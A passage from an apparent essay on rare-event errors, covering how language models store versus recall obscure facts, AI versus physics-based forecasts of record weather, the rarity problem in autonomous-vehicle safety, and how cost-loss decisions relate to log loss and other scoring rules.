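| Encoded and recalled only with thinking | 11 | 19 |
| Encoded but not recalled even with thinking | 4 | 16 |

When it answers without thinking first, the model misses about 40 of the 100 rare facts, though it has encoded about 35 of those 40. Increasing model size improved storage more than recall. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, and recall failures accounted for more of the remaining errors.

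Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. If it passed each test 90% of the time, independently, it would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%. Results on the same fact are surely correlated, so the real effect is smaller. GPT-5 recalled only 83% of encoded facts on the direct questions alone, so a gap remains with fewer tests.

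The definition of encoding seems to capture a real difference between facts. Models built for thinking used it to recover 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but did not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts that they did not encode.

The encoding test closely resembles measuring log loss, since in both the model continues a document. A model can therefore have a low loss on the Wikipedia article about a minor poet and still give the wrong birthplace when a user asks. The article counts toward the average loss, but questions phrased like the user's may rarely occur in the training text.

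A model can also recall one version of a fact and leave out another. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 questions on which web sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. Of the 32 models whose results without search they reported in August 2026, the best, Kimi-K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions. It gave a wrong answer or none of the verified ones on 2.4%, and just one account on the rest. Answers tended to be more complete when the less common account had greater exposure in the source text.

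The low failure rate is weaker evidence about obscure facts than it looks. Pan and colleagues started from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data, but kept only questions for which authoritative sources supported both answers, so many of those facts must also appear elsewhere. Some of the omissions may also reflect the form of the question, since someone asked for a birth date will usually give only one.

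### Whether storage or recall is the limit

Li concludes that storage still limits what models know, while Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main bottleneck. The two studies tested facts of very different obscurity. Even the least-viewed page that Calderon and colleagues used is a Wikipedia article, and they caution that their findings may not hold for other sources. Li's hardest tiers include researchers with only 10 to 50 citations. GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the questions in his sixth tier, but no model exceeded about 28% in the seventh.

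Obscurity may not be the only difference, because some of the misses in Li's test could be recall failures. He asks each question once and without a passage. Comparing models with and without thinking tests this indirectly, since thinking mostly recovers facts that a model already encodes. Li made this comparison for 30 models and found that thinking raised scores by an average of 2.3 points. The gain was largest in the third and fourth tiers and vanished in the seventh, as one would expect if many misses in the middle tiers were recall failures and most misses in the seventh involved facts that the model does not encode.

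The evidence is not conclusive, because thinking made some models refuse more often. A direct test would apply Calderon and colleagues' passage-completion method to Li's obscure questions.

The results are consistent with a model storing facts down to some level of rarity and recalling the rarest of those unreliably. Larger models store rarer facts. The largest store most Wikipedia facts but still recall many of the rarer ones unreliably. The signal-to-noise theory of Smith and colleagues would produce the same pattern. To explain this pattern, the quantization model would have to treat recalling a fact in each kind of context as a separate quantum.

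### Which of these failures are misspecification

If the facts in the world take up more bits than a network can hold, no setting of its weights gets them all right, and the model class is misspecified. But the figure of 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter describes what trained networks have achieved, while the hard limit for 16-bit weights is 16 bits per parameter. A fact missing from a model might therefore fit in the same network with different weights that training did not find, in which case the error comes from estimation or optimization.

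Recall failures look even less like misspecification, since the same weights produce the right answer when the model is given the passage or reasons before answering. This does not prove that other weights would give the answer directly, but Smith and colleagues found that models with the same number of parameters and different training differed in quality by up to 0.23. One such pair was the 405-billion-parameter Llama and a version of it with further training. So at least some of these errors depend on how developers train a network of a given size. Calderon and colleagues suggest adding self-generated questions and answers to the training text, which would make questions less rare as inputs.

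A model that refuses to name a founding year may still have stored it, and its average loss on text would not show the refusal.

### Looking the fact up instead

A system that can search does not need to store every minor poet's birthplace. If it finds the right page, the model only has to read it, which is a common skill, so the rarity of the fact no longer matters much.

Kandpal and colleagues tested this with GPT-Neo models. When they supplied the 300 words around the answer from the correct Wikipedia page, accuracy rose sharply, most of all on rare facts. The models did slightly better on rare facts than on common ones, as people did. When the researchers instead supplied the top three paragraphs from a standard keyword search, accuracy still improved at every level of frequency, especially for rare facts, although the search was a little worse at finding those facts.

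This strongly supports retrieval as a remedy for errors on isolated factual questions, but retrieval works less well for skills. In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) tested small models on words that were rare in their training text. A simple retrieval-like method helped almost all the models tell whether a sentence used a rare word with the right meaning, but it did not help them with the grammar of rare words.

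Retrieval also depends on a decision to search. A system can search before every answer, which takes time and money, or search only when the model detects that it lacks a fact. Models differ greatly in this respect. On the three hardest tiers of Li's test, 98–99% of GPT-4.1's failures were wrong answers rather than declined questions, compared with 3–4% for the smaller versions of GPT-5. A model writing a plan or a computer program may also need a fact that nobody has asked about. If it does not recall that the fact exists, it has no reason to look for it.

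Finally, sources are less reliable about obscure things. While repairing his questions, Li checked various candidate facts from Wikidata against other web sources, and between 33% and 46% of the obscure ones failed. Only a quarter of the company headquarters passed, and they were often out of date. If a search returns one of these wrong entries, the model gets a wrong answer with a citation.

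## Forecasting record weather and road accidents

Looking up facts does not help with events that have never happened before, such as a heatwave hotter than any on record. Weather forecasting is the best-measured case of this problem, because researchers can compare millions of forecasts a year with what followed. Physics-based models calculate future weather from equations for the motion of the atmosphere. Neural networks trained on past weather now often beat them on average error and run far faster. It is less clear whether forecasters can rely on the networks when the weather is more extreme than anything in the training data.

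### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three neural networks with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The networks were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei Cloud, and FuXi from a team in Shanghai.

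The networks learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. For each quarter-degree grid square and calendar month, Zhang and colleagues found the highest temperature in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. Any higher temperature in that square and month in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counts as a heat record, so an unusually mild January afternoon can be one. They defined cold and wind records similarly, using the lowest temperature and the highest wind speed.

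Over land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Zhang and colleagues checked 244,450 squares twice a day, so about one case in 1,100 was a heat record, nearly as rare as a gale in the harbour. The records came from far fewer separate weather events, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring squares.

Across all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three networks had smaller wind errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES did better than every network at almost all lead times, especially short ones. The networks forecast too few records, and their forecasts of record-breaking weather were too mild. Their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if there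 were a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The results for 2018 were similar.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks interpolate between past weather patterns, while physical equations still hold in conditions that nobody has observed. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), Zhang's co-author Sebastian Engelke said that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable". On this reading, the failure is mainly estimation error. Some setting of the weights may forecast unprecedented heat correctly, but nothing in the training data favours it over settings whose forecasts level off at the old record.

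### Why squared error mutes extremes

However, a network can also underforecast extremes after learning their probabilities exactly. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are *deterministic*, meaning that they give a single value for each place and time. Developers usually train such networks on squared error or absolute error. For a forecast x of an uncertain quantity Y, the expected squared error is

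E[(x − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (x − E[Y])².

The forecaster cannot change the variance, so the best forecast is E[Y], the average of the outcomes that remain possible given today's weather. Statisticians call it the *conditional mean*. (Absolute error leads to the median, which also lies in the middle of the distribution.)

Suppose that tomorrow's high in a town has an 80% chance of being 30 °C and a 20% chance of being 40 °C, and that the town's record is 38 °C. The conditional mean is 32 °C, with an expected squared error of 16, compared with 20 for a forecast of 30 °C and 80 for a forecast of 40 °C. Training on squared error therefore favours 32 °C, a temperature that will not occur and would not break the record. Over many such days, the network would forecast no records, although one day in five would bring one. Similarly, when a storm may hit either of two towns, the forecast with the lowest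 expected squared error gives both a moderate wind.

HRES, by contrast, is a single run of a physics-based model, which produces one possible future. Ideally, it would forecast 40 °C on the right share of such days, 20%, but often on the wrong ones. Its expected squared error would be 32, twice that of the conditional mean. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that comparing the two confuses the type of forecast with its quality.

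This explains why the networks forecast too few records, but not fully why HRES had smaller errors on the records that occurred. In the example, the conditional mean is 8 degrees too low on a 40 °C day, a squared error of 64. A random draw of either 30 °C or 40 °C is 10 degrees too low on 80% of those days, so its average squared error on them is 80. An ideal single run would therefore have a larger average squared error than the conditional mean even on record days. To have smaller errors, HRES must use information about the coming day that the networks lack, forecast extremes too often, or benefit from how the test measures error.

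### The forecaster's dilemma

Zhang and colleagues calculated their main error figures only for cases in which a record occurred. A forecaster who always warns of an extreme does well under this kind of scoring, a problem that Lerch and colleagues named the *forecaster's dilemma* in 2017. Someone who forecasts 40 °C every day in the example has no error on the 40 °C days and is 10 degrees too high on all the others, which are not scored.

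One remedy is a *threshold-weighted* score. It counts every day but looks only at the part of the forecast above a threshold chosen in advance, such as the old record u. One common version is

∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz, taken over z from u upwards,

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual temperature y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower is better.

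If a forecaster gives the true probabilities, 80% for 30 °C and 20% for 40 °C, then F is 0.8 between 38 and 40 °C. If the day reaches 40 °C, the score is 0.8² × 2 = 1.28. If it reaches only 30 °C, the score is (0.8 − 1)² × 2 = 0.08, a small penalty for having given 40 °C a 20% chance. The average over all days is 0.2 × 1.28 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.32.

| Forecast | Squared error, all days | Squared error, 40 °C days only | Threshold-weighted score, all days |
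|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 °C (the conditional mean) | 16 | 64 | 0.40 |
| Always 40 °C | 80 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 30 °C or 40 °C at random, in the right proportions | 32 | 80 | 0.64 |
| 80% chance of 30 °C, 20% chance of 40 °C | 16 (using its mean) | 64 | 0.32 |

The true probabilities get the best threshold-weighted score, and the constant warning gets the worst. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that a proper score of this kind can't assess the shape of the tail in the limit. It can still compare forecasts at a fixed threshold, such as an old record.

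Scoring only the extremes can also make forecasts look capped. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond the record* that an ideal forecast of the conditional mean will be too low, on average, for outcomes selected because they were high. Raising the cutoff never reduces this shortfall. Errors that grow at larger margins are therefore weak evidence that a network cannot extrapolate.

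To avoid this dilemma, Zhang and colleagues also compared errors on the cases in which HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted to ECMWF's operational data both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors, though this check covered far fewer cases.

### Rankings that change with the test

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) examined how much the results of such evaluations depend on the choice of score. It compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer network, Aurora. It scored all four models against the same data, using forecasts from 2022 made one to ten days ahead.

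When they counted only the cases in which a record occurred, HRES generally came first, as in the earlier study. But it did considerably worse than every network at the longer lead times under a threshold-weighted squared error over all cases, for the reason shown in the table.

| Model | Heat records missed | Forecast heat records that did not occur | Heat records forecast for each one observed | Wind records missed |
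|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 91% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 90% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 96% |

HRES forecast about 50% more heat records than occurred, so it missed fewer and raised more false alarms. A score that ignores false alarms therefore favours HRES. The threshold-weighted squared error does the opposite, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues concede that this score arguably favours networks trained on squared error, and that it may not suit a user for whom a missed disaster is worse than a false alarm.

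They also tried to measure how much information each forecast contained about the coming weather, regardless of how it was expressed. A forecast that is always three degrees too cool is as informative as a perfect one, since a user can add the three degrees. They therefore recalibrated each model's forecasts into probabilities. On that measure HRES no longer led consistently, and the models contained roughly the same information about records, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), an earlier study using the same method, was more favourable to the networks and found GraphCast ahead of HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time it considered. But the method fits the recalibration to the same data it scores, so it shows what a forecaster might gain from a model in the best case.

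Which model has the smaller error also depends on the data treated as the truth. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the original comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. They kept the forecasts and the list of ERA5 heat records fixed and changed only the data used to measure errors. Two days ahead, GraphCast had a typical error of 1.42 degrees against ERA5, the data it was trained on, while HRES had 2.27 degrees. Against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts, GraphCast's error was 1.40 degrees and HRES's was 0.87 degrees.

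Zhang and colleagues had followed the usual practice of scoring each model against its own kind of data. They also scored HRES and operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather all against ECMWF's analysis, and HRES was still more accurate on records. GraphCast did worse than HRES even though its operational version had trained on data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year. The choice of reference data therefore cannot explain the whole result.

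It also did not change the ranking on observed wind records. In the repeated comparison, HRES had the smallest errors on these records, regardless of which data were used to pick the records or measure the errors. But each network had a smaller error than HRES, measured against ERA5, in the cases where both forecast a wind record two days ahead.

The reversal for temperature also appears in the average over all weather, where GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5 and HRES had the smaller error against ECMWF's analysis. But errors on records hardly affect that average. Heat records made up 0.17% of the cases in the repeated comparison and about 0.35% of GraphCast's total squared error in temperature.

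### Ensembles on record heat

Forecasting centres estimate uncertainty by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The share of runs in this *ensemble* that break a record is their estimate of the probability of a record. Newer networks also produce ensembles. Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University, who was not involved in the original study, said in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) that the three networks tested in the study belong to an "older generation". Zhang and colleagues doubted that ensembles would solve the problem, because the newer networks learn from the same historical data. In a May 2026 talk, they said their own evaluation of such models was still under way.

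In a direct test published on 15 October 2026, Wessel and colleagues compared two neural-network ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The test covered forecasts of land temperatures throughout 2022, made from 12 hours to five days ahead. They also included a version of the ECMWF ensemble with a statistical correction fitted to its 2018 and 2019 forecasts, since weather services rarely use raw output. They counted a temperature as a heat record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for the same grid square, month and hour.

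The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The table gives the improvement in Brier score for heat records forecast three days ahead, and the share of records that were hotter than every member of the ensemble.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over the raw physics-based ensemble | Records above every member, across lead times |
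|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| Physics-based, raw | – | 39–45% |

WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen also assigned about the right total probability to records. Records occurred 0.94 to 0.97 times as often as the two models forecast, so both slightly overforecast them. Records occurred 1.48 times as often as the raw physics-based ensemble forecast, so it forecast far too few.

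Readings from 5,778 weather stations gave the same ranking with smaller margins. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. About half of the station records were still hotter than every member of the network ensembles. Against ERA5, the advantage was inconsistent, and the physics-based ensemble did better on records at some lead times. The two reference datasets, ERA5 and ECMWF's analysis, contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records for 2022, but only 317,268 appear in both.

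Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one year and one variable, and that their results do not rule out limits on the networks' ability to extrapolate. The results show only that any such limits did not make the networks' probabilities for record heat worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. It is not yet known whether this holds for tropical cyclones or extreme rain.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four network ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022, with ERA5 as the reference. Two days ahead, the networks' threshold-weighted scores were better than the physics-based ensemble's by 18–34% for heat records and 34–41% for cold records. Ten days ahead, the gains shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind records two days ahead, three networks were 16–19% better, but a small version of GenCast was 29% worse.

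They then raised the threshold beyond the old record. At two standard deviations above it (measured by how much the monthly maximum varies from year to year), the networks' advantage on heat grew to 55–62%. But only 28 cases in the year were that hot, and much of the gain came from the networks giving such heat less probability on days when it did not occur. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error was about 18% larger than the physics-based ensemble's. So its better score came mostly from fewer false alarms. Reducing false alarms is useful, but it does not show that WeatherNext 2 forecast the most extreme heat well.

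These results suggest that a good part of the original shortfall on heat came from the loss function and the test. Of the four networks, U-Cast provides the most direct evidence for this. Its developers trained a standard network first on absolute error and then briefly on a score for whole probability distributions, and it beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that their comparison does not isolate the effect of this training, because the networks also differ in design and data.

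A local record may also be less novel to a network trained on the whole globe, because its training data may include similar heat from another region. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024 well. The errors may be real where the training data contain nothing similar. Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments in which FourCastNet, another network, forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included such storms. The evidence for such errors holds up better for wind than for heat, because HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records whichever reference data the test used. But HRES no longer had the smallest errors on wind records under some other ways of selecting and scoring the cases.

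### The curse of rarity in driving

Weather researchers can collect tens of thousands of records in a single year, but dangerous moments on the road are much rarer. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the death rate for human drivers at about one per 100 million miles. They also cite California's 2021 figures, in which a person took over from the automated system (a *disengagement*) about once per 50,000 miles.

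A fleet that drove 100 million miles at those rates would be expected to have about 2,000 disengagements and one death. If both rates halved, disengagements would fall to about 1,000, a clear improvement, but expected deaths would fall from one to one half, too small a change to detect. A fleet can therefore show clear improvement in common incidents long before there is enough data to tell whether fatal crashes have become rarer. Confirming a low death rate by driving alone takes hundreds of millions of miles, and common incidents are a poor substitute for data on deaths if the two have different causes.

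Rarity also makes it hard to learn from the data, a problem Liu and Feng call the *curse of rarity*. Safety-critical events are so rare that most of the data contain hardly any information about them, and estimates of how to improve become very noisy.

Suppose that training adjusts one weight of a driving network by averaging the changes computed from many moments of driving. An ordinary moment produces a change of one unit up or down at random, which averages out to zero. One moment in a million is critical and produces a change of one unit in the right direction, so the true average is a millionth of a unit. Over n moments, the random changes leave noise of about 1/√n, which shrinks to the size of the true average only after a trillion moments. If one could set every ordinary moment's change to zero, the noise would shrink to that size after about a million moments, which would contain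 about one critical moment.

Liu and Feng prove a general version. If a share ρ of moments is critical and ordinary moments contribute nothing on average, ignoring the ordinary moments reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of at least 1/ρ. The proof assumes that the suggested changes are typically the same size in critical and ordinary moments, which they argue is most plausible early in training, when the network's weights are still random. Later, ordinary traffic should produce only small changes in a network that already drives well in it, much as the gradient of the common parity task nearly vanished once a small network had learned it. The noise would then be smaller than the theorem implies.

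The critical moments are hard to find. Crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing. Most of the journey before a crash may contain no danger and belongs with the ordinary moments. Training only on emergencies also raises a version of the forecaster's dilemma. The car could start braking for shadows, and this mistake would appear in the ordinary moments, which Liu and Feng assume contribute nothing.

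Predicting danger involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as predicting records. Suppose one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, and a warning system detects 99% of the dangerous moments but gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. It will give about 100 false alarms for each correct warning. To make half of its warnings correct, it would have to reduce its false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

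Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, tried to predict rare dangerous events by reducing the imbalance between safe and dangerous moments in the data in stages. The first model learns to rank dangerous moments above safe ones and discards the obviously safe ones. A second model, trained on the dangerous moments and the remaining safe ones, learns to tell them apart. The last stage adjusts the predicted probabilities using only episodes that ended in a critical event. Bai and colleagues report fewer misses and false alarms than standard methods on data with more than 10,000 safe moments for each dangerous one. They tested the method only on two simulated control tasks, landing a spacecraft and keeping a two-legged robot upright, where a computer can generate as many failures as the training needs.

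## Why rare errors can dominate a high-stakes decision

A warning of a rare danger helps only if someone acts on it, for example by braking, evacuating or staying in port. How much a forecasting error matters therefore depends on both its size and the decision based on the forecast.

### From a probability to a decision

Suppose that a precaution costs C and prevents a harm of size H, which would otherwise occur with probability p. Skipping the precaution has an expected cost of pH, so taking it is worthwhile when pH is greater than C, or

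p > C/H.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) applies this standard cost-loss rule to deciding when a person should review an AI system's answer. A 30% chance of a fault justifies review if the review costs 20% of the loss that a faulty answer would cause, but not if it costs 40%.

On the calm crossing described earlier, the true chance of a collision is one in a million, but the model gives one in a billion. A collision would cost €100 million, and a short detour that rules it out costs €10 in fuel, so the detour is worth taking if the chance of a collision is above one in ten million. The true expected harm is €100 per crossing, so the captain should take the detour. But the expected harm calculated from the model's probability is only 10 cents, so a captain who relies on the model skips it. The expected regret is €90 per crossing, while the model's excess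 log loss is only 5.9 millionths of a nat. Over a million crossings, the expected regret adds up to €90 million and the excess log loss to 5.9 nats.

With a different price for the detour, the same forecasting error may cost nothing.

| Cost of the detour | Threshold | Best choice | Choice based on the model | Regret per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.05 | 1 in 2 billion | Detour | Detour | €0 |
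| €1 | 1 in 100 million | Detour | No detour | €99 |
| €10 | 1 in 10 million | Detour | No detour | €90 |
| €50 | 1 in 2 million | Detour | No detour | €50 |
| €1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | No detour | No detour | €0 |

The error matters only when the threshold lies between the model's probability and the true one.

### Scoring rules as mixtures of decisions

Dividing all costs by H puts every such decision on the same scale, where the harm costs 1 and the precaution costs c, the threshold. The regret is then |p − c| if c lies between the true probability p and the forecast q, and zero otherwise. In the example, the regret is 0.0000009, or €90 divided by €100 million.

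Two results connect these decisions to scores such as log loss. The earlier one, published by Leonard Savage in 1971, describes a curve showing the lowest expected loss that any forecast can reach at each true probability p. If the scoring rule is proper, this curve is concave (it bends downwards), and every concave curve belongs to some proper rule. As p varies, the expected loss of a fixed forecast q follows the straight line that touches the curve at q, so the excess loss is the gap between that line and the curve at p.

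Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, gave a method that covers all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions. Every proper score, under mild conditions, is a weighted sum of the losses from cost-loss decisions, with one decision for each threshold. The weight on threshold c, as *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) sets out, is the rate at which Savage's curve bends at c. For log loss the curve is the entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and for squared error it is p(1 − p). Apart from the sign, their second derivatives are the weights that Parulekar and Liu use for these scores, 1/[c(1 − c)] and a constant. The excess loss is therefore

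∫ |p − c| w(c) dc, taken over all thresholds c between q and p,

where w(c) is the weight, which shows how much the score counts each decision.

For the collision forecast, adding up the weighted regrets for thresholds between one in a billion and one in a million gives 5.9 millionths of a nat, the same as the direct calculation. The table shows how much each range of thresholds contributes to that figure and to the squared error.

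| Thresholds | Share of the excess log loss | Share of the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 39% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 37% | 17% |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 24% | 81% |

For small c the log-loss weight is almost 1/c, which gives each tenfold range of thresholds the same weight. So excess log loss measures the regret of somebody who faces a harm of fixed size and precautions whose costs are spread evenly over orders of magnitude. If the thresholds for the €100 million collision were spread this way between the two probabilities, the average regret would be about €86 per crossing. Levinstein gives the theorem a similar philosophical reading, in which a belief's inaccuracy is the practical loss to expect from it, averaged over the decisions one might base on it.

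If instead the detour always costs €10 and the harm varies, a low threshold c means a very large harm, so regret in money gains another factor of 1/c. The weight becomes 1/c², which gives the Itakura–Saito loss. This loss penalises a thousandfold understatement of the probability equally, however rare the event.

### One chosen decision

A low average loss therefore limits regret over a spread of decisions, but the limit it implies for a single chosen decision is too loose to be useful. Suppose a harbour master knows only that a model's collision forecasts have an average excess log loss of 0.01 nats. The average regret on the decision whether to take the €10 detour could then be as high as about €119,000 per crossing. This would happen if the true chance of a collision were about 0.12% on every crossing and the model's forecast were just below one in ten million. To guarantee an average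 regret below €90, the average excess would have to be below about 1.4 millionths of a nat.

*Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (2024) shows that, for any strictly proper score, forecasts must approach the true probabilities as the excess loss approaches zero. In that limit, every decision comes out right. But an excess loss of a few millionths of a nat is not small enough for this decision.

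People who know their decision threshold can check a forecaster's average loss at that threshold on a Murphy diagram. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) describes these diagrams, which plot average loss at every threshold instead of adding the losses across thresholds. Tammet and colleagues drew them for several ways of combining the reports of two simulated models. At a threshold of 0.5, four of the methods led to the same decisions and so had equal losses. At a threshold of 0.2, simply averaging the two reports gave an average loss 0.182 above that of perfect foresight, compared with 0.165 for the correct method.

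One can also choose a score whose weights suit the decision. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses weights proportional to c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1), a family that includes log loss and squared error. It tries α = 2 and β = 4 to penalize overconfidence in AI agents more heavily. That choice suits moderate probabilities, but its weight falls almost to zero near 0 and 1. It would therefore give the collision error even less weight than squared error does.

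### The argument for putting the tail first

These calculations support a general argument about safety, which has four premises:

1. The decisions that matter most for safety turn on rare inputs or rare outcomes.
2. In those decisions, missing a danger costs far more than taking an unnecessary precaution.
3. Some of the resulting errors cannot be undone.
4. Average loss counts errors by how often they occur and not by what they cost.

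If all four conditions hold, a system with a small average loss can still lead people to make bad decisions where the stakes are highest, and its poor fit to rare cases is the error that matters most.

The claim about average loss follows from the formulas, but it is a weaker objection than it sounds. A correct probability gives the best decision at every threshold, so a developer can train on log loss and leave the costs of different errors to whoever makes the decision. *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) proves regret bounds for this procedure, in which the user applies the costs only after training. The problem with average loss is that it can stay small despite errors that turn out to be serious once someone applies the costs.

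In medical triage, which sorts patients by urgency, underrating a case can do much more harm than overrating one. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, note that underrating an emergency may delay or rule out life-saving treatment, while overrating a minor complaint mainly adds to the use of health services. But precautions against many rare dangers can together cost more than the expected harm. If a ferry faced a thousand separate dangers on each crossing, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing €100 million in harm, the expected harm would be €100 per crossing. A €10 precaution against each danger would cost €10,000 in total.

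Irreversibility enters the cost-loss rule only by making H larger, since a permanent loss does more harm than a repairable one. It also removes the chance to learn, because a captain who has lost the ship can't use the corrected forecast. Log loss captures part of this. Tammet and colleagues describe it as the growth rate of a bettor's money when the bettor divides all of it between the outcomes in proportion to their forecast probabilities. A bettor who puts nothing on the outcome that occurs is ruined for good, which is why the loss is infinite. But the loss depends only on the forecast, so a misjudged collision gets the same score as an equally misjudged card game.

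The premise about rarity is the most doubtful, because many harms come from common errors. The expected harm from a kind of error is its frequency times its cost. If a ferry company's program announces the wrong departure time on 1% of crossings, and each mistake costs the stranded passengers a total of €20,000, the expected harm is €200 per crossing, more than twice the regret from the collision forecast. Rare errors dominate only where the cost of an error rises faster than its frequency falls. This has to be shown for each system and does not follow from a mathematical result about averages.

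### Safeguards that need no exact probabilities

The more practical objection is that nobody has to rely on a forecast of one in a million. A captain who always takes the €10 detour has a regret of at most €10 per crossing, whatever the true chance of a collision, while the regret of never taking it could approach €100 million. To justify the detour, the captain needs only a rough belief that the chance exceeds one in ten million. Similarly, a language model that abstains or passes the question to a person when its confidence is low does not need a precise estimate of its chance of error.

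Developers can also train a model to account for the consequences of errors after it has learned to predict. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that learns to adjust how readily it answers based on a sentence in each prompt stating the reward for abstaining. In training, the rewards ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the reward, so these rewards set thresholds of 20% to 80%. Tolerating only one error in ten million would require a reward of 0.9999999, far outside that range.

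Whether a safeguard can replace an accurate forecast depends on what triggers it. The standing detour applies to every crossing, so it protects against rare outcomes in ordinary situations. A rule such as "stay in port if the weather looks unusual" protects only if somebody recognises the unusual weather, and the harbour program has no wind reading. Referral to a human reviewer has the same weakness if it depends on the model's own estimate. Under Tammet and colleagues' rule, an answer goes to review when the estimated chance of a fault exceeds the threshold, so if the model badly underestimates that chance, the answer skips the review that would have caught the mistake. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* observes that an AI agent's unjustified confidence in success can delay a handoff to a person.

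Standing precautions against every conceivable danger are too expensive, as in the example of the ferry and its thousand dangers, so many safeguards have to depend on recognizing the danger.

### How well models recognise the unusual case

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, tested whether language models abstain when they have no information about a subject. They recombined parts of real names into more than 60,000 names for things that do not exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens. They counted any answer other than an abstention as a hallucination.

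The failure rate depended heavily on the question. When asked whether the thing existed, six widely used open models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time. When asked what the name meant, which presumes that the thing exists, they failed to abstain 33.4% of the time. On invented technical terms, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to abstain 2.8% of the time on the first question and 35.0% on the second. Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, abstention mostly improved up to 14 billion parameters and then worsened at 32 billion.

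Jung and Gonen tested whether abstention on invented names predicts abstention on real ones by comparing rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. Rates on invented names correlated at 0.755 with rates on rare real concepts and at 0.322 with rates on common ones. Invented names are therefore a reasonable substitute for rare real concepts when comparing models, though the rates themselves may differ. The models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common real concepts, so some of their success was general caution. Most of the 21 models were small, and none belongs to the current generation. Jung and Gonen also found that web search often helped commercial systems abstain, because the search found nothing. A search for a rare but real subject may return a few pages and the system may still invent an answer, and some health and security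 settings do not allow searching.

Failing to recognise a case can do more direct harm in medicine. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. Three doctors had decided how urgent each case was. On four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection), none of 128 responses recommended care that was too slow. On two less obvious emergencies, 33 of 64 responses advised patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. These included 28 of the 32 responses about a worsening asthma attack and 5 of the 32 about a complication of diabetes.

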